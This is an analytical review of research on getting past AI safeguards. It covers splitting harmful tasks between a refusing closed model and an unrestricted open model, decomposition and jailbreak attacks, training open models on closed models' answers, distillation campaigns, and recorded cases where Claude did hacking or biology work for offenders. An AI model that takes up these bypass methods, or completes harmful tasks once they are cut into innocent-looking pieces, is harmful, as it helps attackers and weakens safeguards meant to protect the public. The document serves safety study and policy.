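CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models it tested, and in more detail, although it answered fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but didn't check whether the answers were correct, so a fluent but wrong answer would have counted as full compliance. The result shows that someone whose question another model refused could get a reply from GLM-5.2, but not that the reply would help.

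The same report's general science tests give a rough idea of how good such replies might be. On graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, against 90.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 95.5% for GPT-5.5. On harder problems from the same sciences, it scored 74.5%, while the three closed models scored between 79% and 83%. These gaps are small compared with those in exploit building, where Mythos Preview scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2. But the questions are public and have short answers. Planning an experiment or working out why one failed takes a different skill, and an open model could be far behind in that skill even if it came close on these questions.

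## Splitting a harmful task between a closed and an open model

Jones and colleagues tested mixed pipelines with open models that were far behind the frontier, and several pairs succeeded at tasks that neither model could do alone. One pair gained about 40 percentage points, but another did slightly worse than its open model did alone.

### The threat model

A threat model describes what an attacker has and what would count as success. Here the attacker has a set of models *M*. Sending a prompt *x* to a model *m* produces an output *o* = *m*(*x*). A test *r* sorts the outputs, with *r*(*o*) = 1 if *o* is the harmful thing the attacker wants and *r*(*o*) = 0 if it isn't. By turn *n* the attacker has a transcript of everything so far,

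τ = {(*m*₁, *x*₁, *o*₁), …, (*m*ₙ₋₁, *x*ₙ₋₁, *o*ₙ₋₁)}

and a strategy *a* that uses it to choose the next model and the next prompt:

*a*(*M*, τ, *r*) = (*m*ₙ, *x*ₙ)

The attacker wins if *r*(*o*ₙ) = 1 and otherwise tries again, up to *N* turns in total. If *M* contains only one model, this is the usual safety test. With two or more, the attacker can win even if every output of the closed model scores 0, because the open model can produce the output that scores 1.

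The definition must limit the attacker's abilities, because an attacker who could produce the harmful output unaided could "win" with any model by asking it to copy the text. Jones and colleagues consider attackers who are limited either because they want to automate the work and must fix a strategy in advance, or because the models can do things that no human can. Their experiments are mostly about automation. A competent programmer could have done some of the open model's work by hand, so the benefit of using the two models together for such a person is greater volume.

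In the 2025 conference version of the paper, Jones and colleagues also define a model as safe with respect to a harmful task if it fails to accomplish that task by itself, which is roughly what developers test before a release. They reject defining a safe model as one that always refuses to produce harmful output, because a spell-checker, which will correct a threatening letter as readily as any other, would then count as unsafe. A frontier model that refused perfectly would count as safe even if people could combine it with an open model to do harm. On their definition, two models can each be safe for a task that they can accomplish together. A developer therefore can't settle before release whether a model will be dangerous in combination with others, because someone else may later release a model that completes a dangerous pair.

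Jones and colleagues observe that many harmful tasks combine hard but harmless steps, which suit the closed model, with easy but harmful ones, which suit the open model.

### What combining the models added

Jones and colleagues tried four kinds of task: writing working programs with a deliberate security flaw, making explicit images, writing hacking scripts, and writing social media posts that would lower a particular reader's opinion of a politician. A person decided how to divide the work in the first two, and the open model decided in the other two. GPT-4 simulated the readers in the last task, based on old posts.

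In the first baseline, a single model got the whole task in one prompt. In the second, a single model did every step of the divided task. The second baseline matters more because dividing a task can help even without another model.

The closed model in these results is Claude 3 Opus, except for the images, where it is OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3.

| Task | Open model | Open model alone | Open model alone, task divided | Closed model alone | Both |
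|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed code | Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Flawed code | Mixtral | 25.3% | 16.3% | 0% | 31.3% |
| Images of unrealistic scenes | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2% | 2% | 0% | 30% |
| Hacking scripts | Mixtral | 10.8% | 8.5% | 1.5% | 21.5% |
| Posts aimed at one reader | Mistral 7B | 47.3% | 68.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| Posts aimed at two readers | Mistral 7B | 17.7% | 25.3% | 0% | 33.7% |

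The first row is the best evidence for this idea. Dividing the task raised Llama's success rate by about one point, and adding Claude raised it by another 39. Llama refused 46% of requests for flawed code but only 3% of requests to alter code it had already written, yet its success rate barely moved because it still couldn't write good ordinary code. Claude could, although it refused every request that mentioned a flaw.

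The hacking scripts show a smaller gain of the same kind, from 11% to 22%. On the social media posts, however, Mistral 7B gained more than 20 points just from dividing the task, and Claude added fewer than four. When the same posts had to work on two readers at once, Claude added about eight. Jones and colleagues take this as a sign that combining models matters more for harder tasks. They may be right, but one comparison in a simulation is weak evidence.

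They also conclude that success rises with the strength of either model, but their evidence is better for the open model. On the hacking scripts, where neither open model refused more than 1% of requests, Mixtral paired with Claude 3 Opus succeeded four times as often as Mistral 7B paired with Opus. Changing the closed model made less difference. Llama 2 70B wrote flawed code 39.0% of the time with Claude 3 Haiku, the least capable of the three Claude models, and 42.7% with Opus, each with a margin of error of about three points. If weaker closed models are generally almost as useful to attackers, strict limits on a company's best model won't prevent much of this misuse while its weaker models remain easy to get.

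The smaller Llama models did badly in combination, partly because they kept refusing. Llama 2 13B declined more than 80% of requests to alter Claude's code, and its best pairing succeeded only 4% of the time. Jones and colleagues used these models as Meta had released them. Anyone can now download copies that don't refuse, so Llama 2 13B's success rate probably understates what a model of that size could contribute.

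### When the open model holds the pair back

Combining Mixtral with a closed model did little to improve its success at producing flawed code. Mixtral succeeded 25.3% of the time alone and 31.3% with Claude 3 Opus, a difference of about one and a half standard errors, which could be chance. With Haiku, the rate was 24.3%, slightly lower than with Mixtral alone.

Mixtral almost never refused, so refusals can't explain this. One reason is that it could already do a quarter of the tasks, which left less for Claude to add. But Mistral 7B started at almost the same rate, 24.3%, and reached 49.7% with Opus. Both models worked from code that Opus had written for the same problems, so the difference presumably arose in the last step, where the open model had to insert the flaw without breaking the program. Mixtral seems to have been poor at that, since it did worse when it altered its own code than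 when it wrote flawed code in one go.

A simple model makes the point clearer. Suppose the closed model completes the harmless part with probability *p*, and the open model then completes the harmful part with probability *q*. The pair succeeds with probability

*p* × *q*

If *q* is 0.3, no closed model can raise the pair's success rate above 30%. Llama 2 70B rarely succeeded alone because it couldn't write the program, but its *q* was evidently at least 0.4. An open model's score on a whole harmful task is therefore a poor guide to what it would add to a pair. Mixtral, for example, scored far higher than Llama when each worked alone, but lower when each was paired with a closed model.

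Real tasks don't divide this neatly, and a closed model's answers may also help with the harmful part. For the hacking scripts, the open model used Claude's solutions to related problems as examples.

### How much the experiments prove

Jones and colleagues used artificial tasks. Claude 3 Opus wrote the 100 programming problems, the three flaws for each problem and all 130 hacking tasks. They concede that model-written collections vary somewhat less than human-written ones, though they found enough variety to tell models apart. A bigger limitation is that they sought tasks that could be divided. The experiments show that some harmful tasks have hard harmless parts and easy harmful ones, but they don't measure what share of the tasks criminals actually want done are like this.

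Another weakness is that GPT-4 decided whether each program worked and contained the flaw, because having experts check 12,000 outputs would have cost too much. Even some of the researchers struggled to judge the programs without help from a language model. If GPT-4 was equally lenient with every method, all the rates would be too high, but the comparison between methods would still hold. Mistaking polished code for working code would be a more serious error, because it would favour the outputs that began with Claude. The image results are somewhat reassuring, because the researchers labelled the images themselves, in shuffled order and without knowing which method had made each one, and found the same pattern.

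The models are also very old. An open model from 2026 could surely do many of these programming tasks alone, so an attacker would no longer need a closed model for them. The result would now apply only to harder tasks that open models fail at and closed models refuse.

Finally, Jones and colleagues made only weak attempts at jailbreaking, which means using prompt tricks to get a model to answer what it would normally refuse. With a better jailbreak, Claude alone might have done more than any pair of models managed. They reply that real attackers also have limited skill, and that combining models would still work against a closed model that nobody could jailbreak. This shows that the risk is distinct from jailbreaking, but not that anyone would bother to combine models while jailbreaks remained easy. Showing that would require an experiment that tries both.

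### Tests on newer models

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, ran that experiment. (This is the current title of the 2025 paper on covert adversaries.) They define the uplift from an attack on a set of tasks *T* as

Δ(*T*) = *r*_attack(*T*) − *r*_weak(*T*)

where *r*_attack is the share of tasks the attacker completes with the closed model's help, and *r*_weak is the share the open model completes alone. If *T* is too easy, the open model does everything and the uplift is zero whatever the closed model does. Many existing safety tests have this fault. So Brown and colleagues kept only questions that weak open models got wrong at least four times in five, that safety-trained models refused, and that strong models with few safeguards all answered in the same way. From 4,800 candidates they ended up with 50 multiple-choice questions in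 biology.

The open model was the small Qwen2.5-7B, and the attacker could call the closed model twelve times per question. The right-hand column gives the better result from two ways of dividing the questions.

| Closed model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Question divided with the open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
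| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Dividing the question had no advantage over jailbreaking when the model was easy to jailbreak, but it worked almost three times as well as any jailbreak against GPT-5, which resisted jailbreaks best. This is what one would expect from Jones and colleagues' reply. As developers get better at stopping jailbreaks, combining models should become more attractive to attackers relative to jailbreaking.

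GPT-5 was partly resistant, answering only 48% of the smaller questions. Across the closed models, the attack's success rate closely followed the share of these questions that the model answered. To check that the gain came from getting round refusals, Brown and colleagues also divided easier questions that the closed model would answer directly, and this lowered accuracy. They also trained the open model to divide questions better, which improved the results against most of the closed models. With the training that Kaunismaa and colleagues use, the attacker no longer needs the closed model at the time of misuse.

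The 50.6% score is less alarming than it looks. If the questions have four options each, like the ones that Brown and colleagues adapted, blind guessing would get about 25% right, so the pair's advantage over guessing would be about 25 points. GPT-5's 1.3% is below the guessing rate only because refusals count as wrong answers. The test also had only 50 questions, and choosing the right answer from a list is much easier than carrying out a dangerous project.

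A more recent experiment is closer to open-ended misuse but provides less evidence about uplift. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, started from 600 harmful goals in twelve fields. An open model without refusals turned each goal into five innocent-looking questions, another model answered them in separate conversations, and the open model assembled the answers. Four language models then compared the results in pairs and judged which would help an attacker more. Within two families of open models, answers from larger models tended to produce more useful results.

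GPT-5.2 did well in these comparisons, even though it detected that something was wrong more often than any other model. It refused outright only 1.8% of the time but partly refused another 19.2%, and Liao and colleagues argue that a partial refusal can still contain enough for the open model to use. DeepSeek's chat model refused outright 11.1% of the time, and its answers were less useful. This suggests that developers should probably stop models from partly answering questions they detect as suspicious.

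Liao and colleagues' main experiment varied the model that answered the questions but did not include Jones and colleagues' first baseline, the open model's unaided attempts. The results therefore rank the helper models but do not show how much any of them added. Liao and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their judges agreed poorly with one another.

They support the link between scale and risk with a theorem. Let *R*(*n*) be the probability that answers from a model of size *n*, once assembled, give a forbidden result. Let *R*\* be the same probability for an ideal model that reproduced the patterns in its training data exactly. Then

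|*R*(*n*) − *R*\*| ≤ √(½ × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ))

where each Δ measures how far the real model's answers to one of the *k* questions differ, on average, from the ideal model's. Larger models generally have smaller Δs, so their risk has to lie closer to *R*\*. If the training data contain the scattered ingredients of something dangerous, *R*\* is high and a good enough model must come near it. If they don't, the theorem gives no reason to expect danger. Liao and colleagues are careful to present the result as conditional. It is also loose. With five questions and a Δ of 0.4 for each, the right-hand side equals 1, and any two probabilities differ by at most 1. The theorem makes the trend plausible, but it can't tell a developer how risky a particular model is.

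*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested splitting harmful tasks without combining models. It used 253 tasks for agents in a simulated workplace, such as falsifying records or stealing data. The seven agents included the newest closed models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and the open-weight GLM-5.3. Each agent got either the whole task or a series of smaller ones, with its memory of the conversation wiped after each. Six of the seven refused between 88% and 96% of the whole tasks and completed at most 2.8%. When the tasks were split, those six refused between 5.5% and 16.6% and completed between 43% and 68%.

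These results are harder to dismiss as a lenient judge's mistake, because about three quarters of the checks were fixed rules that inspected the simulated systems afterwards. Kothamasu and colleagues also gave the whole tasks to a small Llama model without refusals. It refused none of them, but it also completed none. Neither a model without refusals nor, in most cases, a more capable model was enough on its own.

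But a single agent performed all the pieces, which is the older approach, and none of the pieces was openly harmful, so there was no step for an open model to take over. The result therefore doesn't show that a pair would do better. If tasks like these can be cut into pieces that a closed model will accept, attackers may need pairs less than Jones and colleagues supposed. GLM-5.3 was one of the six agents that refused most whole tasks and then did most of the pieces, so someone with that model could do the entire job on hardware they control, without a closed model. The stronger models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer of the divided tasks than the smaller GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, apparently because they overthought them.

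None of these studies repeats Jones and colleagues' full comparison on the best closed and open models of late 2026. There is strong, recent evidence that dividing tasks defeats refusals. The evidence that adding a closed model to an open one helps an attacker is also good, but it covers only 2024 and 2025, so for now conclusions about newer models have to be extrapolated from it.

### Measuring the information in an answer

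All of these experiments test whether the attacker ends up with the harmful result. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose a finer measure that quantifies how much a set of harmless answers helps the attacker. The paper builds on the 2023 argument that a filter can pass every part of a forbidden text.

A security adversary, such as a jailbreaker, wants the model to produce a particular forbidden output, and either gets it or doesn't. An inferential adversary wants to learn something forbidden and doesn't care whether the model ever says it. A model that is perfectly secure against security adversaries can therefore still offer no protection against inferential ones.

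Suppose the attacker has a harmful question *q* whose correct answer is *a*\*. Let *p*(*a*\*|*q*) be the attacker's confidence in that answer beforehand, and *p*(*a*\*|*h*, *q*) the confidence after collecting a pile of answers *h* from the model. The leakage is

*p*(*a*\*|*h*, *q*) × log [ *p*(*a*\*|*h*, *q*) / *p*(*a*\*|*q*) ]

The logarithm measures how much the confidence has grown. The factor in front is needed because growth alone can mislead. Increases from 10% to 90% and from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but only the first leaves the attacker confident of the answer. With natural logarithms, the formula gives a leakage of 1.98 for the first and 0.02 for the second.

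Glukhov and colleagues measured this with two small open models as attackers and a larger model, protected by filters, as the source. On biology questions that the filter considered unsafe, Mistral 7B gained 0.95 on average by asking smaller questions, compared with 0.43 from a standard jailbreak. Asking smaller questions also set off the filter about a third as often. It did better than the jailbreak in all four comparisons of this kind, though the difference for Mistral on chemistry could easily be chance.

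What can a developer do about such an attacker? Suppose a defence guarantees that no single answer leaks more than ε on average. If the answers don't reinforce one another, *k* answers leak at most *k*ε, and otherwise they can leak more. Glukhov and colleagues describe one defence with this guarantee. It gives the model's real answer with probability

*t* = ε / (the most that any one answer could leak)

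or always, if that fraction exceeds 1, and an empty reply the rest of the time. The trouble is that honest customers get the empty replies too, so the model's usefulness also falls to a fraction *t* of what it was. Say the worst answer could leak 1 unit, and the developer wants to keep the total under 1 unit over 100 questions. Then ε is 0.01, and the model answers one question in a hundred.

Nobody would pay for that, but a developer wouldn't apply the defence to questions about cooking, and a more general result in the paper allows for this. It limits how much an honest customer can learn under any defence of this kind, and the limit is low only if the customer's question overlaps with the harmful one. Vaccine researchers and security engineers therefore lose the most, because their ordinary questions are the ones an attacker would ask. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*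 (2026) finds a similar trade-off for defences that track requests over time, when the developer can't tell which accounts belong to the same person.

Glukhov and colleagues compare the situation to the history of data privacy. People once thought that removing names from a database made it anonymous, until researchers identified individuals by combining the remaining details with other sources. The field responded with differential privacy, which limits what anyone can learn about one person from all of a database's answers combined, with some loss of accuracy. The analogy is good, but privacy engineers have an easier job because a database has a known list of people to protect. To apply the leakage limit, a developer would need a list of every harmful question and an estimate of what each attacker already knows, and no developer has either.

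Measured leakage should depend on what the attacker knows, although this is awkward in practice. The dependence matters especially for mixed pipelines. In these experiments the attacker is the open model, so both probabilities in the formula are the open model's. A better open model knows more to begin with, which leaves less for the closed model to leak. It may also be better at drawing conclusions from fragments, so that the same harmless answers leak more. The amount a closed model leaks can therefore change when someone else releases an open model. On the biology questions, Mistral 7B got 0.95 out of the larger model, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama got only 0.59.

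## Training an open model on a closed model's harmless answers

Splitting a harmful task between two models requires using the closed one again for every new task. Kaunismaa and colleagues tested a method that needs the closed model only at the start. They took open models whose refusals other people had already removed and trained them on a safeguarded closed model's harmless answers in a related field. This training made the open models better at hazardous chemistry tasks. They still fell short of the closed model, but the gap shrank when a newer closed model supplied the answers.

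### Performance gap recovered

The study reports its results as performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (*m*(*F*) − *m*(*W*)) / (*m*(*S*) − *m*(*W*))

Here *m* is the score on a task, *W* is the weak open model before training, *F* is the same model afterwards, and *S* is the strong closed model. Suppose the open model scores 1.0 before training and 1.8 after, and the closed model scores 3.0. The gap was 2.0 points and training closed 0.8 of them, so the PGR is 40%. If training had lowered the open model's score to 0.9, the PGR would be −5%.

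The ratio is unreliable when the two models start with similar scores. If the closed model scored 1.1 in this example, a chance gain of 0.1 would count as recovering the whole gap. Kaunismaa and colleagues therefore took eight tasks that Anthropic had earlier used to test its filters and averaged over only those where the closed model's lead was more than four times its standard error.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied the answers in the main experiment and also served as *S*. Of the four open models in the study, Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, recovered the largest share of the gap, 38.8%. The smallest, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, recovered 24.7%.

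To test whether any extra training would have had the same effect, Kaunismaa and colleagues also trained each open model on its own answers and, separately, on a similar amount of text from open textbooks. Both gave small gains at best, and some models got worse.

| What Llama 3.3 70B trained on | Gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Textbooks | −4.6% |
| Textbooks rearranged as questions and answers | −1.7% |
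| Harmless answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38.8% |
| Harmless answers from Claude 4 Opus | 71.1% |

The textbooks went no further than undergraduate level, so these results leave open whether specialist literature would have helped. But they show that the closed model supplied something a user could not get by downloading a free textbook.

The last row of the table is the most worrying because the recovered share nearly doubled when the same Llama model was trained on a newer closed model's answers. Within both Anthropic's and OpenAI's model families, training on answers from each newer release improved Llama more than training on answers from the one before.

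The 71.1% still measures progress towards Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not Claude 4 Opus. In the invented example, suppose a better teacher raised the open model's score to 2.4. The open model would have recovered 70% of the gap to the old closed model, which scored 3.0, but only 47% of the gap to a new closed model that scored 4.0. A fixed reference is the right choice for studying misuse because it shows how the open model's own ability changes, but it can't show whether open models are catching up with the frontier.

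With so few tasks, each one also has a large effect on the average. On one task, the Llama trained on Claude 4 Opus's answers recovered about 180% of the gap, so it did much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the average includes all eight tasks, the other seven averaged only about 55%.

### What the training changed

Learning to sound like Claude evidently explains little of the gain from training on Claude's answers. Kaunismaa and colleagues tested this by training Llama on answers of similar length and format from other fields. The closest field gave 33.7% and the next closest 28.6%, but the more distant ones gave between 7% and 17%. The 17% is probably too high, because one of the eight tasks turned out to belong mainly to the field that gave that result.

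Answer length could also have distorted the results, since longer answers tend to score higher. On one task, doubling the length of Llama's answers might have produced an apparent recovery of 44% with no improvement in quality. The researchers kept answers to roughly the same length in every experiment except an early test of whether more training data helps. More data did help on some tasks, but performance on others stopped improving early.

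The training did more than repair the damage from removing Llama's refusals. On a set of harmless research problems, the original model scored 0.87, the version without refusals scored 0.81, and the trained version scored 1.41.

Kaunismaa and colleagues call their method an elicitation attack, a name that suggests it brings out ability the open model already had. Their evidence is mixed. On one task, Llama never found a correct overall approach before training, but found one in 11% of 40 attempts afterward. On another, its success rate fell from 23% to zero. When the researchers supplied a correct approach, the trained model generally used it at least as well as the untrained one. So the training seems to have improved Llama's general competence in the field, while adding some facts and erasing others.

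### How far to trust the scores

A language model compared each answer, part by part, with reference answers from other models and scored it from 0 to 8, where 4 meant that it was as good as the references. An older method counted how many expected technical terms an answer contained. Llama recovered 61.5% of the gap by that count, but a wrong answer can easily contain the right terms. When Kaunismaa and colleagues planted realistic mistakes in good answers, the older method lowered the score for only about a tenth of them. The new method did so for about half, so it still missed many errors that could ruin a procedure.

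Paid chemistry experts also read 120 pairs of answers and said which answer in each pair would be more useful to a novice. The grader picked the same answer as the experts 88% of the time. Choosing by the number of technical terms matched the experts' choice 75% of the time, and choosing the longer answer matched it 72% of the time.

That is decent support for the grader's rankings, but PGR depends on the size of the differences, for which the support is weaker. The correlation between the strength of the experts' preferences and the grader's was 0.54, where 1 would mean that both ranked the pairs in the same order by strength of preference. The experts also saw only four of the eight tasks, mostly those where training had helped least, so the largest reported gains had the least human checking. I am fairly confident that training helped, but much less confident that it recovered 39% of the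 gap rather than 25% or 50%.

Nobody tested a physical outcome either. The grader and the experts only read text, and a procedure that reads well may fail in a laboratory. Scores on the harmless research problems suggest that room for failure remained. The trained Llama scored 1.41, recovering roughly 30% of the gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored about 2.8, but procedures published by chemists scored 4.6. Kaunismaa and colleagues think these problems are harder for models than the hazardous tasks, so the shortfall on those tasks may be smaller. Even so, a model can recover much of the gap to a stronger model and still give unreliable answers, because the stronger model's answers may be unreliable too.

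### What safeguards prevented, and what it cost

To estimate how much the closed model's safeguards had helped, Kaunismaa and colleagues trained Llama on harmless answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and, separately, on harmful answers they got by jailbreaking the same model. Training on the harmless answers recovered 33.7% of the gap, compared with 50.9% for the harmful ones, so limiting an attacker to harmless answers cut the gain by about a third.

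This comparison understates the effect of the safeguards. An attacker who could get harmful answers from Claude would not need to train Llama, because using Claude directly gives a PGR of 100% by definition. Compared with that, an attacker limited to training on harmless answers lost about two thirds of Claude's advantage. The harmful training set also excluded everything that mentioned the substances in the test, which a real attacker would have no reason to do.

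Progress in closed models can outweigh the effect of their safeguards. Training on harmless answers from Claude 4 Opus (71.1%) improved Llama more than training on harmful answers from the older Claude.

Blocking harmless answers as well made a closed model nearly useless for one kind of legitimate question and prevented none of the measured gain. Kaunismaa and colleagues repeated the experiment on a demonstration system that Anthropic had protected with strict classifiers. The system refused 99.92% of their first set of harmless questions and wouldn't answer even basic questions about chemistry, so no company could sell it to chemists. A different set of harmless questions got enough answers for Llama to recover 49.0% of the gap, compared with 47.2% using answers from a similar model without the classifiers.

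The results from distant fields are better news for developers. If only closely related material improves the open model much, a developer needs to restrict only that material, perhaps to vetted users. The restriction would again mostly burden honest specialists, in this case chemists.

### After the training, the closed model is no longer needed

When an attacker splits a task between a closed model and an open one, the closed model's developer has some chance to notice each time. An attacker who instead trains the open model on the closed model's answers needs the closed model only beforehand, when every question is harmless and the attacker may not have chosen a target. Suspending the account afterwards achieves little, because the trained model runs on the attacker's own hardware. One capable person could also train a model and publish it, just as people already publish models with refusals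 removed.

Training takes more skill and computing than typing questions into two chat windows. An easier alternative is to show the open model examples of the closed model's answers each time it gets a task. In Kaunismaa and colleagues' tests, this recovered at most 17.5%, and adding more examples didn't reliably help. Training was clearly more effective, although the settings in these tests differed slightly from those in the main experiment.

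The method also undermines any safety test that a developer runs only once, before releasing an open model. Llama's weights stayed the same throughout these experiments, but attackers could make the model more capable whenever a better closed model came out. A developer's judgment that Llama was safe could therefore have been right at release and wrong a year later. Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest that open developers test for this kind of gain before release and allow for future closed models. This requires guessing about models that don't exist yet, and they admit that the solution is imperfect.

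The models in the study are now old, and current open models, even without help, may well do better on these tasks than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It is unclear whether a 2026 open model would gain as much from training on a 2026 closed model's answers. A stronger open model has less to learn from the same closed model, but closed models have improved too.

### Distillation on an industrial scale

Companies also train their models on answers from other companies' models, in far larger quantities and for commercial reasons. This is usually called distillation. According to Nathan Lambert's article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* in the newsletter Interconnects, the word originally meant training one model to match the probabilities another assigns to its possible outputs. Most people now use it for any training on a stronger model's answers, which includes what Kaunismaa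 and colleagues did.

Developers routinely use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about distilling another company's model without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes campaigns by seven Chinese labs and attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. Several of these labs publish open-weight models, so what they extract from Claude can end up in a model that anyone can download.

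The campaigns mostly sought general abilities such as reasoning, coding and using software tools. Anthropic reports from its own research, without giving figures, that a distilled model can help people achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either. This seems to conflict with Kaunismaa and colleagues' finding that training Llama on answers from distant fields helped little. Both could be true, because their training set was tiny compared with those of the campaigns, and a large improvement in general reasoning could help with almost any task.

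One campaign directly targeted a dangerous ability. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills before releasing GLM-5.3, but gave up because the model's cyber safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, expressly because they considered the safeguards on those models weaker. If this account is right, safeguards can hinder distillation, but a lab that meets strong ones can switch to a competitor's model with weaker ones, and some of GLM-5.3's hacking skill may have come from closed models.

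Anthropic also argues that models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards. People strip the refusals from open models anyway, so the capability that distillation adds is the greater concern.

### How much distillation explains

American security agencies take the strongest view. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) names six companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. It alleges that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Some of the details need caution. The advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models it says DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until September 2025.

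Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. The ministry also described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use on Chinese models. A foreign ministry spokesperson credited China's progress to self-reliance, though Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026) notes that she had not read the reports. The three labs that Anthropic named in February had not responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, covered an earlier accusation against it in June.

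Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Anthropic competes with these labs and uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips, which it has long supported. But there is also evidence of the copying from outside Anthropic and the American government. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that Chinese organisations are using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways. AsiaOne carried the finding in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

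The size of the benefit from copying is much less certain. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that answers from frontier models give a new model's reasoning a good start, but denies that they are the main driver of Chinese progress and doubts that losing them would do great harm. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, think distillation plausibly has a significant influence, and single it out partly because it is easier to stop than other sources of help. The number of exchanges reflects how hard the labs tried but doesn't measure how much their models improved. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the copied answers, as Kaunismaa and colleagues did on a small scale.

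Cutting off access to closed models might not end distillation. Lambert observes in *How distillation is used today* that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to act as teachers, and may be easier to learn from because researchers can modify them. An open teacher without refusals would also answer harmful questions. But it couldn't pass on abilities that only closed models have, so an attacker who wanted those would still need a closed model's answers.

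Developers can more easily catch a company copying their model than an individual. Anthropic looks for huge volumes of repetitive requests that focus on a few abilities and come from many coordinated accounts. Someone repeating Kaunismaa and colleagues' experiment would need far fewer answers, and their requests could look much like those of an ordinary customer with a lot of questions.

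## What recorded cases of misuse show

In most published cases of misuse, people used a closed model alone. In others, they used an open model alone or combined models. Only one case clearly involved someone sending refused requests to a different model, and Anthropic, which reported it, doesn't say whether that model was open-weight. The published cases are a poor guide to how common each kind of misuse is, because most of the detailed reports come from companies that can monitor only their own customers.

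### Closed models used alone

Anthropic's September 2026 report, which covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, has some of the fullest accounts. In four hacking cases it describes, Claude did much of the technical work.

| Offender | What Claude did | Recorded harm |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies | Ran phishing, rebuilt malware that security software had detected, sorted stolen data | Mail taken from at least eight organisations, and over 300,000 identity records from a North African government body |
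| Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | Looked for ways into networks and extracted data | Over a terabyte taken from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Searched for unknown software flaws and wrote exploits | About fifty organisations targeted, with students' and citizens' personal data taken |
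| One French-speaking political activist | Developed an exploit and built a search engine for stolen personal data | At least 14 organisations breached, and supporters of a political movement exposed by name |

The activist's case is the most striking of the four because the activist worked alone. None of the attacks depended on a wholly new technique. Claude added labour and speed, and Anthropic concludes that skill no longer separates state spies from ordinary criminals. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a Chinese state-sponsored group that handed much of an operation to Claude in September 2025. A year later, Anthropic found the same approach in every class of attacker it investigated.

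Less dramatic misuse follows a similar pattern. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The most common use was writing malware and other offensive tools, which 67.3% of the accounts did, according to *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

Many of these people had little need for an open model because they could get around Claude's refusals. Claude refused nine out of ten of an Iranian malware developer's openly malicious requests, but the developer did better after breaking the work into what looked like ordinary web development. A group in Yemen that was building guided weapons also split its work across sessions and hid its purpose. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all, and the group test-fired a rocket. The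 test apparently failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. Both the developer and the group used task decomposition with a single closed model, a method that had worked well in Kothamasu and colleagues' simulated workplace.

Apart from one attempt at distillation, none of the cases in the September report involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic attributes this to the safeguards on those models. That may well be the reason, but the report would look the same if Anthropic had failed to detect other misuse of them.

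### The biology cases

The same report describes five cases in which people used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Anthropic banned accounts, but its filters let a good deal of the work through. The press mostly presented the cases as a success for the safeguards. *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (CBS News, 2026) and *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) both led with the blocking.

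One case comes very close to a mixed pipeline. In May 2026 a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed work at a military research institute to change a mosquito-borne virus in ways that affected how well it spread and evaded immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave AI model access to dozens of life scientists in countries where Claude isn't available. The platform's developer knew that refusals annoyed these customers and had built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the sensitive requests Claude would refuse.

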